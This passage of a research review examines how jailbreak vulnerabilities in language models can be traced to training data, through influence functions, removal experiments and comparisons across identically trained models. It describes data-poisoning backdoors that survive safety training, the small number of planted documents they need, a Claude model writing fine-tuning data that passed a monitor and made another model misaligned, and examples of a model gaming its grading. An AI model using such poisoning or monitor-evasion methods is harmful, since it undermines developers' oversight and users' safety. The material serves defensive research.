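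The researchers then took harmful answers from the fine-tuned models and checked whether each method's top-ranked training example was one of the harmful ones. LiSSA and DataInf are two ways of approximating the influence function. Representation similarity compares the model's internal state at the last token of each text and uses no gradients. The results for Llama 2 were:

| Harmful and harmless examples | Expected by chance | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
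|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 60 | 25% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 20 and 230 | 8% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

In the last mixture, DataInf did no better than chance and LiSSA did much worse. In one case, the methods traced instructions for insider trading to harmless examples about recycling paper and linear regression. Representation similarity found fewer of the harmful examples than the table suggests: with Mistral and the last mixture, its top 20 included only 16.1% of them. A pretraining corpus would be a far harder test, since the relevant documents could be much less than 8% of the total.

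Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failure, including that the curvature correction does almost nothing. When most directions have little curvature, the damping dominates, and (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to the identity matrix divided by λ. The scores then reduce to plain gradient similarity, which explains why methods with and without the correction gave similar results. Another reason is that fine-tuning doesn't settle at a clear minimum, so the scores change from one checkpoint to the next.

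Their third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which may not reflect changes in behavior. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved Llama 2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data made it unsafe. This objection is weaker than it seems. The influence on f is the change in weights multiplied by the gradient of f, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. It can therefore account for two changes of equal length having completely different effects on refusal.

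### Replies and newer benchmarks

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest reply to these results, because it identifies a fault in the usual calculation and shows that correcting it helps. The usual loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Its gradient is proportional to 1 − p, so it almost vanishes for tokens the model has learned well (at p = 0.99, the factor is 0.01). The tokens that taught the model a fact may therefore contribute almost nothing to the score, and averaging over all the tokens in a document dilutes their contribution further.

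They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient has the same direction but lacks the factor 1 − p. They also kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. To test the changes, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With 50 documents per fact and many distracting documents, plain gradient similarity found 1% of the right documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, token selection alone to 30%, and both together to 100%.

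Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents from another dataset of facts and retrained the model. With the largest removals, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for a method called TRAK, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. This is better evidence than a ranking test because it shows the model depended on those documents.

The same fault may have affected the harmful-data test. Li and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes through the mixed data, so the models may have predicted the harmful answers almost perfectly, which would make the gradients for those answers tiny. However, Yu and colleagues tested only facts with one-token answers, so their finding may not apply to refusals, which involve a choice between whole responses.

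The usual methods still struggle when many documents contain the same fact. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. A habit such as completing a command would come from far more than 50 documents.

Representation similarity is also worse at finding unsafe training examples when the data includes refusals and other safe responses to unsafe requests. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first, with 1 being a perfect score. With Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity scored 0.989, but its score fell to 0.585 when the researchers added these safe responses. The score of LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.627 to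 0.372. The score of WildGuard, which classifies each example rather than tracing outputs to training data, barely changed.

The attribution methods flagged many safe examples as unsafe because they resembled unsafe ones. Representation similarity may therefore owe much of its success in the harmful-data test to detecting the style of harmful requests and answers. A query that subtracts the refusal should help, but Jiao and colleagues did not test one.

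No method did best on all of their tasks. Gradient methods beat BM25 on facts once the researchers had changed names in the documents to remove words shared with the queries. BM25 did very well in Yu and colleagues' test, where the documents and queries shared unusual names. An optimized prompt is more like the case without shared words, so BM25's good results on facts are weak evidence of how well it would trace an attack.

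Because so many methods disagree, a researcher could keep trying them until one traces the response to the suspected slice. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns of this risk and finds that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete view. Choosing the methods and the query before looking at any scores would reduce the risk. Even methods that agree may not predict the effect of an intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

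### Pretraining documents and a weakness that appears later

No published study appears to have attributed the success of an adversarial prompt to particular pretraining documents. Jiao and colleagues looked for unsafe examples in fine-tuning data, including some from a jailbreak benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*Correcting Large Language Model Behavior via Influence Function*, 2024) traced unwanted responses to training examples and used the influence scores to retrain the model, but they did not attribute attacks to pretraining text. Grosse and colleagues searched pretraining data, but for the causes of behaviors such as role-playing.

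One obstacle is that a pretraining document influenced the model's weights before it learned to refuse, but the failure to refuse appears only after post-training has changed those weights. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing pretrained models, even though a fine-tuned assistant had written the response about being shut down. That won't work for a jailbreak, because a model without safety training has no reliable refusal for the prompt to overcome.

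Bao and colleagues connected the two stages by treating post-training as a search that stays near the pretrained weights θ_pt. It minimizes

L_post(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where α sets the strength of the pull back toward θ_pt. If a document shifts the pretrained weights slightly, the final weights θ_post shift by α(H_post + αI)⁻¹ times as much. The influence of a pretraining document z on the final behavior is therefore

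df/dε = −α ∇f(θ_post)ᵀ (H_post + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_pt)

Bao and colleagues leave out the constant −α, which does not affect the relative sizes of the scores.

In the one-parameter example, pretraining on 0, 0, 0 and 4 gives a fit of 1. If post-training has the loss ½(θ − 5)² and α is 1, the final fit is 3, halfway between 1 and 5. Without the 4, pretraining would give 0 and post-training would give 2.5. Removing the 4 therefore lowers the final fit by 0.5, compared with 1 after pretraining alone. In general, post-training with curvature h preserves a fraction α/(h + α) of the change in the pretraining fit.

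In a network with billions of weights, the curvature h varies by direction in weight space. Safety training makes h high in directions that strongly affect its examples, and there it largely overrides pretraining. In directions that its examples don't constrain, h is close to zero and almost all of the pretraining effect remains. This is a mathematical counterpart of mismatched generalization, which suggests that the formula suits the problem, at least in principle.

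The evidence for the formula is limited. In the two pairs of models that Bao and colleagues examined, fine-tuning had moved the weights by no more than 8% of their original size, which fits the assumption that they stay close. But the developers had not used the penalty, which Bao and colleagues added afterward to make the calculation possible. On a fact-tracing test with a model of 560 million parameters, the two-stage formula beat the ordinary one when the damping was small, but it still missed many of the right documents.

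Bao and colleagues also applied the method to dolly-v2-3b, an early assistant, which had wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article it ranked as most influential explained that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that bakers in Kyoto made a similar one in the 19th century. The article is relevant, but it contradicts the answer, so it is an unlikely source of the mistake. To save time, they had scored only articles similar in meaning to the query. This guarantees relevant results and would exclude many possible sources of an attack.

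Reinforcement learning in post-training adds a further difficulty. The formula assumes a fixed set of examples and a fixed loss, as in supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training responses, so a change in pretraining would also change the later data. Stopping the analysis after supervised fine-tuning would avoid this problem, but the results of *Similar Models Learn Differently* suggest that it could miss the effect altogether.

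## Adding or removing data to test a suspected source

Influence scores only estimate how a model would change if its training data changed. In an intervention, the researcher adds or removes the suspected text, trains a new model and checks whether the adversarial prompt works on it. This is the strongest test of a source because the researcher controls what differs between the models. Two published models usually differ in size, tokenizer and post-training as well as in pretraining data, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

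### Designing the comparison

The comparison requires two corpora that are the same except for one slice, with identical post-training and several pretraining runs for each.

A researcher who removes code from a corpus like Olmo 3's, where it makes up 6.89% of the text, can either train on less text or add 7.4% more of everything else, including web pages. Both options change something besides the amount of code. It is more precise to replace the removed slice with text that resembles it but lacks the suspected feature. For instance, to test whether models learn to carry out commands from command-line examples, the replacement could be code files that contain no such examples.

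Removing text from the pretraining data tests whether a weakness depends on that text, while adding text tests whether it can produce the weakness. The results can differ. For example, if either of two slices of the data is enough to cause the weakness, it will remain when only one is removed.

The researcher also has to separate the effect on the adversarial prompt from a general change in how often the models refuse. One way is to subtract the change on a control prompt:

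effect = [R(full, attack) − R(full, control)] − [R(changed, attack) − R(changed, control)]

R is the average non-refusal rate over all the runs on a corpus, and the control uses the same harmful requests with optimized strings that failed. Suppose removing code lowers R from 60% to 35% with the attack and from 20% to 15% with the control. The gap between attack and control shrinks from 40 to 20 percentage points, so the effect is 20 points. The other five points of the drop with the attack come from models refusing more in general.

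An optimized prompt found on one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the slice, so the researcher should exclude the model used in the search and compare the prompt's success on the remaining models from each corpus. A new search against the models trained without the slice is also worthwhile. If it finds different prompts that work just as well, the slice explains why the first prompt worked but not the models' overall vulnerability.

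### Planted triggers after post-training

Researchers can be certain of a behavior's source when they planted the documents that cause it. Planting documents in training data to change a model's behavior is called data poisoning. If the behavior appears only when the prompt contains a particular string, the string is a trigger and the behavior is a backdoor.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether planted behaviors survive post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, with planted text making up 0.1% of the total. All the models, including clean ones for comparison, then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning for helpfulness and safety.

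| Planted behavior | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of responses |
| Repeating the prompt, including private text | Yes | Survived, and in models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Favoring a chosen product or a false fact | No | Survived, as a consistent bias |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe responses |

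The gibberish backdoor also persisted when planted text made up only 0.001% of the data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed the backdoor.

The attempt to overcome refusals is the most relevant to adversarial prompts, and it failed, although the trigger often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues judged the responses with a safety classifier, which is less likely than a keyword test to count such text as a successful attack.

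They suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn something as complex as a coherent answer to a harmful request, because they trained on only about 5% of the Dolma data. They also contrast their result with work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team planted those backdoors by fine-tuning a finished model, which may affect the model more strongly than scattered pretraining documents.

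Two features of the experiment may have made the refusal backdoor easier to remove. The planted documents and the safety training both took harmful requests from the same public dataset, so the safety training was well suited to overwriting what the documents had taught. The requests were also in plain language, which safety training covers best. Mismatched generalization predicts weaknesses where safety training has gaps, so the backdoor's removal is weak evidence against it. Judging by the models released with the paper, each combination of size and planted behavior was pretrained only once, though the pattern across five sizes makes chance a less likely explanation.

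Adding text to pretraining data can also make models safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents to an existing data mix improved a model's alignment and complemented post-training, with little effect on its general abilities.

### The number of documents needed

A source can be a tiny part of a corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the pretraining corpora of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest also on half and double that amount. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, corpus size and number of planted documents, for a total of 72.

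The planted behavior was again to produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents, not their share of the corpus.

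The pattern held for a second behavior, switching from English to German. To save money, the researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia-6.9B and continued its pretraining with planted examples mixed in. Further training on clean text then slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they mixed in the planted examples.

Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger for answering harmful requests, but only in fine-tuning data. In Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples. For Llama, this held even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a study of whether planted pretraining text can make a deployed agent take a particular action, cites this work as evidence that planted behaviors survive post-training. But Souly and colleagues state that they did not test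 whether their pretraining backdoors survive it.

This result suggests that removing most of a source may not be enough in a removal test. If 1,000 documents teach a behavior like this one, a filter that removes 75% of them leaves 250, and the model will probably still learn it. Getting down to 100 would require removing 90%, or 99% if there were 10,000 to begin with. A researcher who removed GitHub code but left programming tutorials on web pages could therefore see no change even if code was the cause.

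These thresholds come from documents written to teach a single association. Ordinary documents use a token in many ways, so it could take far more of them to produce a weakness. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn.

Planted triggers would also make a good test of tracing methods. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers add harmless backdoors to large pretraining runs to study when such attacks work. Researchers could use the same models to check whether a corpus search or an influence score finds the planted documents. A method that can't find 250 planted documents is unlikely to find an unknown source of similar size.

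### Filtering out harmful knowledge

The largest removal experiments target the content of harmful answers rather than the prompts that elicit them. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which amounted to 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A more selective version passed such documents to a classifier during the last stage of pretraining, and replaced those the classifier rejected with scientific documents it had approved. This kept the amount of science similar.

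The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, with no apparent loss of other abilities. When they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they scored at about chance. Optimized prompts did little to recover the missing knowledge, and the models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They could still use the information when the prompt included it.

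This is strong evidence that the removed text was the source of the knowledge. It doesn't show whether filtering affects refusals, because the models weren't instruction-tuned and so had no trained refusals for an adversarial prompt to overcome. The error bars come from repeated attacks on the same models, so they don't measure variation between pretraining runs.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did measure attacks on a safety-trained model, which had 1.7 billion parameters. For its pretraining data, they filtered harmful text, rewrote some of it to explain its dangers, added refusals and moral lessons, and marked harmful passages with a tag that the model could later steer away from. Together, these changes cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%, but that result doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

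There is evidence that filtering alone can make models more vulnerable to attack. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Maini's team and a second group both found that, after safety training, models pretrained on filtered data were sometimes less robust to certain attacks than unfiltered models. O'Brien's team also tested some of Maini's models and found that a filtered one was not consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

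Their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, is that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model can pick up such a tendency from many kinds of text, and may need to have seen harmful behavior to learn to avoid it. The studies behind this hypothesis also differ in model size and training.

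### Removing the text that makes a string effective

To test why an adversarial prompt works, a researcher needs to remove the data suspected of making the model comply, rather than the data that taught it the harmful information. Suppose a code-like prompt gets a model to answer a dangerous biology question. Removing biology text might leave the model just as willing to answer but unable to do so accurately, while removing code might restore the refusal and leave the biological knowledge in place. An attack success rate that counts only accurate, harmful answers would fall in both cases, so the researcher has to measure refusal and accuracy separately.

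| What the removed text taught | Non-refusal rate with the attack | Accuracy of the remaining answers | Harmless requests in the same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts in the answer | Little change | Lower | Answered normally |
| The association that makes the string effective | Lower | Little change | Answered normally |
| How to read that form of text | Uncertain, with more confused responses | Lower | Answered poorly |

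No published experiment appears to have produced the pattern in the second row for an optimized prompt. Chang and colleagues' tests of models trained without code come closest, but most of the attacks did not resemble code, and the average non-refusal rate hardly changed.

Filtering out biological knowledge has worked, but that is not a strong reason to expect the second pattern, because a habit such as carrying out whatever follows a command seems more like a tendency than a fact. Documents of many kinds could teach it. An unusual token that occurs in only a few sources would be a better candidate for removal.

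### When clean data strengthens poisoned data

The effect of adding a document to a model's training data can be hard to predict from the document's content. O'Brien and colleagues also added false biology texts to the last stage of pretraining, expecting to suppress the dangerous knowledge further, but the filtered models often scored higher. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more attentive to biological concepts, which helped them guess the answers.

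A document's effect also depends on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered ordinary questions in German.

The researchers next added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. The extra training did not explain the change, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, and a model trained only on twenty times as many lists for Michael answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

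The effect also appeared in experiments that did not involve the unusual case of a model passing on a trait through unrelated text. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 examples of obsolete bird names for a user named Michael made it respond like someone from the 19th century 8.1% of the time when a prompt mentioned him. Adding 20,000 examples of modern bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%. In a third experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading when the system prompt asked it to. Mixing these examples with normal answers raised the rate of misaligned responses under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

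Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean data resolve an ambiguity in the poisoned lists, where the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together. From the poisoned lists alone, the model could link German to either one. It links German mainly to the task, because the task is a larger feature of the text and needs a smaller adjustment. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so they produce no German. The clean lists have neither Michael nor the German influence, so adding them rules out the task and leaves the name.

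Their simple regression model gives the share L of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set the strength of training's bias against linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 5,000 perfectly matching clean examples raises L to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves L at 0.03.

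The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% does not test the formula. The prediction about unrelated data mostly held. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German responses to zero. In the grading experiment, mathematics problems did not increase misalignment, but general instructions increased it somewhat, to 9.7%.

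With unlimited matching clean data, the formula becomes 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on their share. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretraining, but the resemblance may be a coincidence. In the fine-tuning experiments, extra clean data weakened the effect once there was less than one poisoned example per training step on average, and 250 poisoned documents are probably spread much more thinly than that in pretraining.

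### Blaming a single slice

A removal test can mislead when a behavior depends on two slices of data together. In the German experiment, removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones eliminates the German responses. Two researchers who each removed a different slice would both conclude that theirs caused the whole 72-point effect, even though neither slice produces it alone.

Detecting this requires four corpora, with both slices, only the first, only the second, and neither. The interaction between the slices is

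I = R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

where R is now the rate of the behavior being studied. If the original model never answers English questions in German, I is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0, or 72 points. An interaction of zero means that the effects simply add up, as they do when a researcher sums influence scores by slice. If either slice were enough to produce the full effect, I would be −72, and removing only one of them would make no difference.

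Code could interact with other text in the same way. A model might learn that a bracket signals a command to carry out only because it has seen both code with brackets and prose that gives similar instructions without them. Removing that prose could then weaken a code-like attack. It would be reasonable to call code a cause of the weakness in that corpus, but the same code might not cause it in another corpus.

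Clarke and colleagues used two small language models, poisoned data they had constructed, and mostly a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They did not test pretraining. A large pretraining corpus contains many contrasting examples of most things, so its poisoned text would rarely lack clean text for comparison. The effect is more likely in a small post-training dataset with its own distinctive format.

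Choosing which documents to remove is also difficult, because harmful effects don't always come from text that looks harmful. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026) had a Claude model try to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly through fiction and role-play. A researcher who removes only the documents that look harmful could therefore leave the real source in the data and wrongly conclude that the source lies elsewhere.

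Claude wrote that data specifically to get past the monitor, so ordinary pretraining text may rarely have the same effect. Researchers can still run a removal test by choosing documents for their high influence scores rather than their appearance, then comparing the result with that of removing the same number of random documents from the same sources. If both removals change the non-refusal rate by the same amount, selecting by influence score has not found the documents responsible.

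## Does the same data produce the same weaknesses?

If a weakness comes from the pretraining data, a new model pretrained on the same data should have it too. If it doesn't, the weakness comes at least partly from the individual pretraining run, and a search of the corpus can't fully explain it. Chang and colleagues measured how much weaknesses depend on the run in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), which is also the source of the earlier figures for models pretrained without code.

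### The 150 models

The experiment started from the *DataDecide* suite, which has three pretraining runs at 1 billion parameters for each of 25 data recipes. Each run had its own seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave each pretrained model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models.

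They tested the models on 3,212 prompts that each wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak. Of these, 2,000 came from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The other 1,212 came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and combine 300 requests with 91 human jailbreak templates. Neither source is a collection of optimized prompts.

Every model gave 20 responses to every prompt, about 9.6 million in total. The classifier WildGuard judged which were refusals. Each model has a profile of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt, and comparing two profiles shows whether the same prompts work on both models.

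### Correcting a correlation for noise

The Pearson correlation between two profiles is 1 if their rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. But 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model answers a prompt half the time, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. So even two identical models would have a correlation below 1.

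To remove this effect, Chang and colleagues used a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a × ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. A profile's reliability is the correlation it would have with a second profile measured on the same model. To estimate it, they made one profile from the odd-numbered responses and another from the even-numbered ones. If these half-profiles have a correlation of h, the reliability of the full profile is 2h/(1 + h). For example, h = 0.896 gives a reliability of 0.945, which is typical of these models. If both profiles have that reliability, a measured correlation of 0.930 becomes 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

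As a check on the method, the researchers post-trained twelve of the models again with the same seeds, changing only how the processors shared the work. The measured correlation between the new models and the originals was 0.945. The corrected value was 0.9999, as it should be if the two sets have the same weaknesses.

### Which prompts work

| What two models share | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval |
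|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Changing the pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.984 − 0.811 = 0.173. Changing the recipe as well lowers it by another 0.032. Sharing a run therefore matters 0.173/0.032 = 5.4 times as much as sharing a recipe, with an interval of 4.0 to 7.2. The three correlations were in the same order for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

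If each profile is the sum of independent parts that come from the recipe, the run, the order of the post-training examples and what all the models have in common, the correlation between two models is the share of the variation between prompts that comes from the parts they share. On this reading, 77.9% of the variation is common to all the models, while the run adds 17.3%, the recipe 3.2% and the post-training order 1.6%. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that the run determines most of a model's weaknesses.

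The most effective prompts also work well on other models. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on others. These prompts worked 99.4% as often on a model from the same run, 93.1% as often on one from another run of the same recipe, and 91.9% as often on one from a different recipe.

Much of this agreement arises because some templates are stronger than others and some requests are easier to get answered. On the HarmBench prompts, the researchers subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only how much better or worse each combination works than expected from those averages. The correlation was still 0.946 for models from the same run, but fell to 0.421 for different runs of one recipe and 0.365 for different recipes.

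### How often models fail to refuse

These correlations do not depend on a model's overall non-refusal rate. Adding ten percentage points to every rate in a profile would leave its correlations unchanged, so the recipe could change how often prompts work overall while having little effect on which ones work.

The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training order for 19%. However, the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With a second classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%. This is therefore weak evidence that data matters more than the pretraining run for how often models fail.

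Even if it does matter more, comparing single models can easily miss it. Scores on WildGuard's scale vary between recipes with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. They also vary between runs and post-training orders, so one model's score estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Three runs per recipe would cut the standard error to about 2 points, and 12 would cut it to about 1.

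Another way to reduce this noise is to start from the same partly trained model, as *Similar Models Learn Differently* did. During preference tuning, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the copies that had finished pretraining on web text, but by 24.0 points in those that had finished on safety text. The fall was smaller only when the safety text came last. The experiment didn't test whether the final text also changes which adversarial prompts work.

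### Attack rankings and fingerprints

A ranking of attacks found on one model may not hold for a model from another training run. Of the 91 templates, the same one ranked first on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of the changes in first place are due to noise.

Larger leads were also unreliable across training runs. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons with a model from the same run, 25.3% with a model from another run of the same recipe, and 26.6% with a model from a different recipe. A researcher who explains why one template beats another on a single model may be explaining a difference that would reverse in another run.

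The profiles are distinctive enough to identify which pretraining run a model came from. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference, then matched each remaining model to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98% were correct on average.

They then tried to identify the data recipes of runs that were not among the references, and succeeded for 24 of 50 models (48%), compared with 4% by chance. The recipe leaves a recognizable pattern in the weaknesses, even though its average effect on the correlations is small.

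### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more from identical starting weights, on the same data in the same order. The results still differed because processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a separate test of this effect, the weights of identically configured runs already differed after the first training step.

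After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another. For the same recipe, the average was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run. In further reruns, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

The reruns also saw the same documents as each other and still differed almost as much as runs with different seeds, which rules out different training documents as the explanation for the main result. Runs with different seeds may have seen mostly different documents, because each model trained on only 100 billion of the trillions of tokens in their recipe, DCLM-Baseline. Even a complete record of the training data would not fully predict which prompts work.

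About half of the difference between runs seems to come from how strongly each prompt activates a model's internal refusal signal. Chang and colleagues measured this signal along a refusal direction, much as Aziz and colleagues did for different languages. They edited one model as it generated responses, so that the signal for each prompt matched its strength in a model from another run. Over 12 edits, this closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for the same run. Assigning the signal strengths to the wrong prompts made the models less alike. The edits covered only one recipe.

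### Human labels and different safety data

WildGuard could exaggerate the agreement between models from the same run if it repeated its mistakes on similar responses. To check this, two of the paper's authors labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each response or how WildGuard had labeled it. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models that shared only a recipe. The interval, 0.036 to 0.294, excludes zero but is wide, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. WildGuard's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. WildGuard also labeled 212 refusals as compliance, but only 10 compliant responses as refusals.

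The choice of safety data mattered a great deal. Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public datasets. Among models trained on the new examples, the pattern was the same as before, with a correlation of 0.966 for the same run and 0.788 for different runs of one recipe. But between models trained on different safety data, the correlation was only 0.558 for the same run and 0.470 for different runs.

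Changing the safety data therefore changed the profile more than changing the pretraining run did, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Nearly all of the unexpected drop was on the WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation between models from the same run was 0.390, compared with 0.821 on the HarmBench prompts. This difference may be because the original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak.

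This test used only one main recipe and one alternative set of safety data, but it changes how to interpret the 0.779 figure for models that share neither a run nor a recipe. Those models still share their safety data, which probably explains much of their agreement. For prompts like these, the post-training data may be a better place to look for a source than the pretraining corpus.

### Recipes that leave out a slice

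Four of the recipes are versions of Dolma 1.7 with part of the data removed. One of them leaves out Flan, a collection of tasks written as instructions.

| Data recipe | Correlation between runs of this recipe | Correlation with the other 24 recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 0.828 | 0.792 |
| Without code | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Without mathematics or code | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| Without Reddit | 0.796 | 0.783 |
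| Without Flan | 0.829 | 0.796 |

None of these recipes stands out. Models trained without code have the highest correlation with the other recipes of all 25, which suggests that code doesn't have a large effect on which of these prompts work. Removing Reddit or Flan didn't clearly change how often the models failed to refuse. The corrected rates were 28.4% without Reddit, 26.7% without Flan and 28.7% with the full corpus. Even the drop without Flan, 3.7 points on WildGuard's scale, is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

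C4 is another check because its filters removed most code. Its models have a correlation of 0.786 with those trained on the other recipes, close to the overall average of 0.779.

These comparisons are limited because 16 of the 25 recipes consist entirely of filtered web text and have no separate code slice. A high correlation with the other recipes therefore mostly shows agreement with models that also saw little code. A more direct test would compare, on each prompt, the full Dolma models with the versions trained without code. Chang and colleagues released the judge's labels for each prompt, so other researchers can run this test without training new models.

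The recipes also overlap heavily. Some are filtered versions of others, and three are mixtures of DCLM-Baseline and Dolma. The overlap probably makes the effect of data look smaller than it would between unrelated corpora.

Results from the most unusual recipe, which keeps only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline documents that a classifier rated most educational, support this view. Its models have a correlation of 0.794 across runs but only 0.647 with models from other recipes. That difference of 0.146 is close to the 0.179 difference between the correlation of its models within a run and their correlation across runs. Strong filtering can therefore affect which prompts work almost as much as a new run does. These models also had the highest non-refusal rate on WildGuard's scale, 66.4%.

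### How a slice could matter for a few prompts

An average over thousands of prompts can hide a large effect on a few. Suppose removing a slice changes the non-refusal rate by 50 points on 30 of the 3,212 prompts and has no effect on the rest. The variance of the rates is about 0.122 in these models, and the change would add about 0.0023. Two otherwise identical profiles would still have a correlation of √[0.122/(0.122 + 0.0023)], or 0.99. The average correlation between models from different runs would fall from 0.811 to about 0.803.

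The observed drop between recipes, from 0.811 to 0.779, is four times as large. Producing it would take 50-point changes on roughly 140 prompts. The recipe's small average effect is therefore consistent with a slice of the data controlling the results on a few dozen prompts. Planted triggers are an extreme case, since a few hundred documents can determine how a model responds to one string.

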